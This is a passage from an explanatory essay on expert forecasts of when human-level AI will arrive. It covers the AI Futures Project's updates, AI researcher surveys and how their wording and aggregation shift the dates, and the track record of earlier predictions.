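The AI Futures Project does expect this. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development. Its forecasts use a ladder of milestones:

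- An automated coder is good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without any AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

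Only the last of these clearly amounts to strong AI. An automated coder might be hopeless at running a school.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. They based this mainly on METR's time horizons, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years, and he reduced this to one year. He also shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

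By a rough calculation, those two changes move the date two years earlier. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours in April 2026. Reaching a working year, or about 2,000 hours, would take a little over ten doublings. At four months each, that leads to late 2029. With Kokotajlo's earlier numbers, reaching three working years would take twelve doublings of 5.5 months, which leads to late 2031. Nothing in the calculation concerns how an automated coder would work. Kokotajlo's own medians are earlier than either result, so he evidently expects progress to speed up along the way.

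In November the group's forecasts moved again, mostly because of a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, conclude that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. All six authors now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029.

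They reached 2027 by extending several trends:

| What they extended | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's "research taste", or judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
| How much more productive AI company staff say it makes them | mid-2028 |
| How far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| The speed-up from each point gained on Epoch AI's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
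| Their own model, adjusted to fit the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The February date is the least reliable. The model produces many possible futures, and even in Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4% of them had AI speeding up progress this much by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues discarded the rest and took the median of those that matched. But if the model gave an observation such a low probability, it may well be wrong, and the few futures that match may be a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland's team acknowledges this and spends part of the post looking for the mistake. When they also required the model to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

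The other dates are closer together than independent forecasts would be, because they all depend on how fast AI has recently been changing research at a few companies. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress is also very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and at the low end the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments took their advice, human-level AI could arrive later than predicted, even if the forecast were otherwise sound.

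### Company leaders, bloggers and sceptics

A week later, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the same blogger says a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is a little less likely than not. Barring a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. "Superintelligence" typically means AI that can do nearly everything better than people, which goes well beyond strong AI.

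OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company had an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that it might completely fail to meet this goal, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). The date is a goal rather than a forecast, and companies have reasons to set ambitious goals.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, found that more than half of the company's employees think AI could do at least four-fifths of their present jobs by 2030. Only 5% of US workers expect that for their own jobs. The paper also found that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults think AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The staff know these systems well, and many of them do the kind of work that AI is best at. But people who expect fast progress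 are more likely to join an AI company, and even if AI could do most of the work at Anthropic, it might not be able to do most of the work at a hospital.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called *AI 2027* a work of fiction. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, said in January 2026 that many people had moved their dates later over the past year as they noticed how uneven AI's abilities were. This was true of Kokotajlo's group at the time. HotNews.ro reports that the group had moved its date for superintelligence to 2034, but it has since moved its forecast earlier. Murray also said that the real world has enormous inertia. That point is less likely to become outdated, but it concerns how quickly AI changes society more than when someone builds it.

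A small poll in October 2026 gave more mixed results. The news site Cybernews asked 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research when AGI would arrive, defining it as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The median answer was therefore three to five years, or roughly 2029 to 2031.

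Nearly a quarter of the researchers thought AGI had arrived, which shows how much the answer depends on the definition. Current models can already do a wide range of intellectual tasks, but nobody claims that they outperform strong professionals in every office job. Only 3.9% of the researchers thought AGI couldn't be built, so most of the disagreement is about when it will arrive.

### Whether the dates fall in the 2030s

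The main forecasts, in order of date, are:

| Who | When they answered | How many | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | 6 | Superhuman AI researcher | probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | 6 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | 1 | Automated coder | mid-2028 (median) |
| Researchers in the Cybernews poll | October 2026 | 103 | Wide range of intellectual tasks at a well-trained person's level | 2029–2031 (middle answer) |
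| Patel | by November 2026 | 1 | Superintelligence | by 2030 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | 1,580 | HLMI | 2042 (50% chance) |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | part of the panel | AGI, as the panel defined it | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Panel experts | April–May 2026 | most of the panel | AGI, as the panel defined it | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | 1,580 | Machines able to take over every occupation | 2098 (50% chance) |

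AI Impacts showed most of its questions to only some of the 1,580, so fewer people than that answered each one.

Few of these dates fall clearly within the 2030s. The Cybernews poll reaches the start of the decade, and Kokotajlo's group gave a date in the 2030s in January but later changed it. In February 2026, 59 people who lead work on catastrophic risks also gave a median of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI. But the forecasting panel's median expert gave only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Averaging 2028 and 2050 gives 2039, but neither of the groups behind those dates considers the 2030s the most natural answer.

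Different definitions don't explain most of the gap. If they did, the harder events would have the later dates. A top-expert-dominating AI has to beat the best people at almost everything, while the panel's AGI only has to beat a 90th-percentile professional at most office tasks. Yet the AI Futures Project gives the harder event about an even chance of happening before 2028, and the panel doesn't give the easier one an even chance until the late 2050s. HLMI is harder still in one respect, because it includes physical work, but AI researchers expect it about fifteen years before the panel expects AGI.

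Some of the difference might come from the panel's other conditions. Its AGI has to be on sale at a limited price, and most of the panel has to agree that it exists, which could take a few years. The panel also answered six months before the METR report. But these are unlikely to explain a thirty-year gap. The AI Futures Project mostly expects AI to speed up its own development very soon, while the panel's median expert apparently doesn't.

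No single group of experts can settle the question. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five kinds of expert and finds that all five have shortened their estimates in recent years. It places AGI before 2030 within the range of expert opinion but finds none of the forecasts especially reliable. Todd (2026) argues in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most recent forecasts were too slow, which is a reason to give the early dates some weight.

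### The route behind the dates

None of these forecasts depends on anyone copying a brain. The AI Futures Project extrapolates trends in the measured abilities of today's language models to estimate when AI will reach a milestone. HLMI and the panel's AGI are defined by what a machine can do, so a brain emulation could in principle satisfy either definition. But neuroscientists' median date for a human emulation is 2125, so few respondents can have based their forecasts on one.

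The shortest forecasts assume that AI systems will take over more of AI research, speeding up progress until the automated researchers develop a machine that can do everything else. Under this view, the last system that humans build needs to be very good at AI research but doesn't need general intelligence. AI research happens almost entirely on computers and often has clear measures of success.

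*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how far the automation of AI R&D has gone. The best systems complete research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023. Staff at leading companies now delegate core research work to teams of AI systems, and some delegate all their coding. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete, and systems that score well on benchmarks don't always make people more productive. According to the paper, the possibility of full automation within the next few years should be taken seriously, which is a weaker claim than saying it will probably happen in 2027.

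Many researchers doubt that current methods are enough to reach AGI. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 AI researchers. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% of them considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling current AI approaches would achieve AGI. The article is a shaky source, since its headline repeats a forecast that Kokotajlo had abandoned months earlier, but the figure is roughly consistent with other evidence. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% that current methods might be enough, and 19.4% that they are enough.

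The AAAI question was about a method, not a date, though the result is often taken as evidence that AGI is far away. A researcher who thinks scaling won't work might expect a better idea next year or not for a century. In a Cybernews poll of 103 people, 68 thought AGI existed already or would exist within five years, and 54 thought it needed a breakthrough. Those groups add up to 122, so at least 19 people held both views.

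The meaning of "scaling current approaches" also matters. If it means training larger models on more text, developers have already partly moved on. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) summarises the 2026 report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a panel that assesses the field every five years. The report says that scaling is running into limits on data and computing power, and it describes a shift to models that reason before answering. A respondent who said no to the AAAI question might have been thinking of scaling without these changes. If so, their answer is weak evidence about the systems that developers are building now.

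The sequence of events in the shortest forecasts could still happen even if human-level AI requires new ideas, because language models that were good enough at AI research could look for the missing breakthrough themselves. The sceptics' strongest reply is that current systems may be unable to find fundamentally new ideas. Language models can already write most of a research team's code, but choosing what to investigate is a different skill. The AI Futures Project expects this skill, known as research taste, to keep improving at a measurable rate. If it stops improving well below the level of the best human researchers, AI will speed up research without replacing the people who direct it, and the 2027 dates will be too early.

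## How far the expert forecasts can be trusted

AI Impacts calculated its 2042 date for HLMI by combining many researchers' estimates, so it could have reported that year even if no researcher had named it. Wording the questions differently or combining the answers in another way could have produced a very different year.

### Two questions about nearly the same event

In 2023 Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 1,714 AI researchers about HLMI, which concerns *tasks*, and 774 about machines taking over every *occupation*. The two events should be close together, but their dates were 69 years apart, and every round of the survey has had a similar gap:

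| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(The 2138 comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put full automation 122 years away. Grace and colleagues later revised the 2022 date for tasks from 2059 to 2060.)

Grace and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the gap. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be automated late. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have estimated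 when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions were to consider only feasibility.

Readers mostly see the earlier date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, and one gave the dates for both tasks and occupations.

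Surveys also define HLMI differently. In a 2019 survey by another team, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), it meant machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is a much easier standard to meet, so the two surveys' dates aren't directly comparable.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for a year and the other half for a probability. Adamczewski lists the median answers for HLMI before any processing:

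| Probability given | Median answer | Years given | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years | 10% |
| 50% | 20 years | 20 years | 30% |
| 90% | 50 years | 40 years | 50% |

The organisers assigned people to the halves at random, so both should hold roughly the same opinions. Yet people asked for the year gave a 50% chance after 20 years, while people asked for the probability gave only 30% after 20 years and 50% after 40. When Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, the wait for a 50% chance was 17 years with one wording and 34 with the other. They don't know which is more accurate, so the published date of 2047, a wait of 24 years, combines the two with equal weight.

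This suggests that many researchers don't have a settled date and work one out when asked. Their answers are still informative, since the expected wait under both wordings was shorter in 2023 than in the combined forecast from 2022. But a difference of five or ten years between surveys with differently worded questions means little.

### Turning answers into one date

Each respondent gives three pairs, each a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each person's pairs, then average the probabilities from these curves for each year.

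The type of curve doesn't matter much. Adamczewski objected that the standard one, a gamma distribution, often can't pass through all three of a person's answers, but when he replaced it with curves that could, the combined forecast hardly changed. Using the median instead of the average changed it a lot. Suppose three researchers put the chance of full automation by 2060 at 1%, 5% and 90%. The average is 32% and the median is 5%. A few people who expect automation soon can therefore raise the average in the early years, and a few who think it will never happen can hold it down later. For occupations, the averaged forecast reaches 20% by 2051 but doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

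Averaging the years would be worse. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years, so among people asked when full automation would have a 50% chance, the average answer was about 784,000 years away. Three "never" answers among 380 people would be enough to produce that average.

Adamczewski preferred to combine the questions about tasks and occupations and take the median. His forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He says he has very little confidence that the median improves on the average, so 2073 is another defensible summary of the same survey rather than a correction of 2047. A single date also leaves out how widely the experts disagreed. He shows that a quarter of them put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

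### Who answers

The response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024. A low rate is a problem only if the people who reply hold different views from those who don't. To reduce this risk, the organisers wrote to every author they could reach at the chosen venues, described the subject vaguely as "the future of AI progress", and offered $50 to anyone who took part.

AI Impacts also compared people who replied with people who didn't, and found that researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to take part. Those researchers expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. The shortage of respondents from the leading AI companies probably also made the forecast date later.

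Choosing people because they are interested in AGI has the opposite effect. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a widely quoted survey in 2012 and 2013. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that only 29 of the survey's 170 respondents came from a list of the hundred most cited AI authors, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI. The median date was 2040, and according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) the AGI groups gave the earliest estimates. People who think AGI is centuries away are unlikely to attend a conference about it. But researchers who work on narrow problems, such as reading mammograms, may never have thought hard about AGI, so neither group is obviously better.

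### When forecasters share their evidence

Averaging many guesses works well when people make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel out. It works badly when they share a mistake. Suppose that each forecaster's date is typically wrong by s years, and that a share r of the variance in their errors comes from a source they have in common. With n forecasters, the typical error of their average is:

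s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

If each forecaster is typically wrong by 10 years and their errors are independent, the average of a hundred forecasts is typically wrong by only one year. If half the variance in their errors is shared, the average is typically wrong by about 7.1 years, hardly better than the 7.4 years for ten forecasters. Adding more people who rely on the same evidence can't remove the shared error.

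Forecasts of AGI in the 2030s may share evidence in this way. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance by 2034 of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Its main quantitative argument is METR's time horizons, and it recommends the modelling of the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts also rely on those time horizons. If METR's tasks make AI look more capable than it would be in an ordinary office, both forecasts will be too early for the same reason. Their agreement would be much better evidence if one of them were based on something else, such as how long industries have taken to automate.

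### Early predictions

In 1950 Turing expected machines to pass his test 30% of the time by 2000. Good also expected a machine far beyond human intelligence by 2000, but nobody had built one by then. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was right that it would not arrive before 2005, but most of his 25-year range has passed.

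Some early forecasters were less optimistic. When Donald Michie polled people attending lectures at University College London in 1972, most thought human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away. It had not arrived by 2022, as they predicted.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, dating back to 1950. By 2012, 15 of them had failed. AI was 16 to 25 years away in 21 of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts and 13 of the 33 they attributed to other people. They concluded that experts were no better at predicting AI than anyone else, and that experts tended to choose a date close enough to make their work seem important but too distant to embarrass them during their careers. They also tested a popular joke that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying,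 and found it wasn't true, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Their comparison of experts with everyone else was wrong because they had misread a spreadsheet column, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so Kurzweil, Moravec and Good appeared in both groups. Both authors accepted the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions correctly, 54% of those by AGI researchers fell between 10 and 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The data are sparse, but it seems to be mainly people with a special interest in AGI who tend to predict strong AI in 10 to 25 years.

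Several current forecasts fall in the same range, which is a reason for some suspicion that experts are just repeating "about twenty years". The 2023 and 2024 surveys put HLMI 24 and 18 years ahead, and the forecasting panel's median expert puts AGI 24 years ahead if it arrives this century. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* also found that recent predictions were distributed much like older ones, which is weak evidence that forecasters weren't learning from events. But the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys gave much longer waits before ChatGPT came out, so they weren't just repeating a stock figure, and people who respond to evidence should have shortened their forecasts afterwards.

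Armstrong and Sotala's theoretical argument, which didn't depend on the spreadsheet, is that people become good at predicting when they quickly find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do every day. So far, the only way to find out whether a forecast of AGI for a given year was well judged has been to wait for that year to pass. The nearest substitute is to score the same forecasters on smaller questions.

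### Recent scores

The largest such test began in 2022, when 169 superforecasters and experts took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. Four of them concerned AI's results on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The table shows how likely each group had thought the results that actually occurred:

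| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Four results that surprised people all stem from faster progress in language models. The forecasters therefore made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones, so the results are weaker evidence against their forecasts than they first appear.

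The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Over all the questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Neither group's typical member beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, which is a point in favour of forecasters who extrapolate.

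Forecasts over shorter periods have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the best score was 72.6%. The largest error was 20 percentage points, on the cybersecurity test Cybench. An Open Philanthropy analysis of an earlier tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting website, also found that people had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

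In October 2026 Todd compared several groups over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and that AI experts had done better but were still too slow. Company leaders were the only ones who were mostly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18. Some of his numbers are striking:

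- In August 2025 he forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The companies passed $100 billion in July.
- In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median date for solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to confirm it.

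The researchers in that survey expected machines to do *every* task by 2042, twelve years before they expected machines to do this particular task. Their answers are consistent only if machines could outdo every human mathematician and still fail at problems that no human had solved.

Todd's comparison isn't neutral, because he had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and he chose which forecasts to include. But he reports his own failures, including a $225 billion revenue forecast that may prove too high, and most of the outcomes are easy to check.

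He also cites the AI Futures Project's grading of *AI 2027*, which found that events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At that speed, an event that the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after its publication, would happen between July 2027 and February 2028. This is a good record for such an aggressive forecast, although the group graded its own forecast. The scenario even underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company an annualised $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

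### Dates that move both ways

The recent trend has been towards earlier dates, but with reversals that would soon have misled anyone extrapolating from the latest change. The researchers' date for full automation moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in the next survey. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) reported in March that the Metaculus forecast for strong AGI had moved later, to about November 2033. By 26 July, Metaculus's own list of questions showed October 2032 for the first general AI system, which appears to be the same question.

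News reports can make these changes look larger than they are. The best example is the claim that Daniel Kokotajlo has postponed AGI to 2034. Voss puts AGI in the headline, but the article gives the early 2030s for autonomous coding systems and about 2034 for *superintelligence*. The 2034 figure dates from January 2026 and may be his group's rather than his own, since his median for an automated coder before April was late 2029, not the early 2030s.

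The comparison with 2027 is also wrong because, as Todd notes, *AI 2027* described the year its authors thought most likely, not their median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and 5% in 2031, with smaller chances after that. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2031, when the total reaches 50%. A reporter who quoted her most likely year first and her median a year later would announce a four-year delay, even though her forecast hadn't changed.

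Voss's article appeared in October 2026. In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Someone who read only one of the two articles would be badly misled about which way opinion was moving.

### Whether AGI should now come sooner

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, which is some reason to think they are also underestimating how soon AGI will arrive. Todd attributes his own errors to expecting that progress, which sped up in 2024, would fall partly back to its old rate. Someone who made that mistake when forecasting FrontierMath probably made it when forecasting AGI.

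The size of the correction is much harder to work out. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, about five years later, but AI nearly reached that score in one year. If the panel's experts are also wrong by a factor of five, their 24-year wait for AGI shrinks to about five years, and their date moves from 2050 to 2031. If they are instead wrong by the same four years, their date moves only to 2046. A record of short-range forecasts can't show which correction is right.

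A benchmark is also a different target from AGI. It has fixed questions and an agreed way to mark them, so developers can measure their progress and train for it. HLMI arrives only when machines can do the last and hardest task, while the surprises so far have come from the tasks on which AI improves fastest. In 2023 researchers expected that machines would be able to install the wiring in a new house in 17 years, and a high score in mathematics is little evidence of whether that estimate was too long. Forecasters have also been right so far to expect no large effect on GDP or employment.

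Researchers don't seem to derive their long-term forecasts from their short-term ones. Between 2022 and 2023, their dates for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by an average of only one year, with 11 of the tasks moving later, but their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier. Something other than those tasks must have changed their minds, perhaps a general impression that AI was advancing quickly.

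The benchmark record therefore supports moving the later dates earlier, but gives little support for any particular year. It also doesn't show which forecasters to trust. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks. Although superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did, the superforecasters on the institute's 2026 panel expect AGI three years earlier than the experts do.

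The tournament's next questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result depends on one philosopher's opinion, but it will at least test a forecast about AGI rather than about a benchmark.
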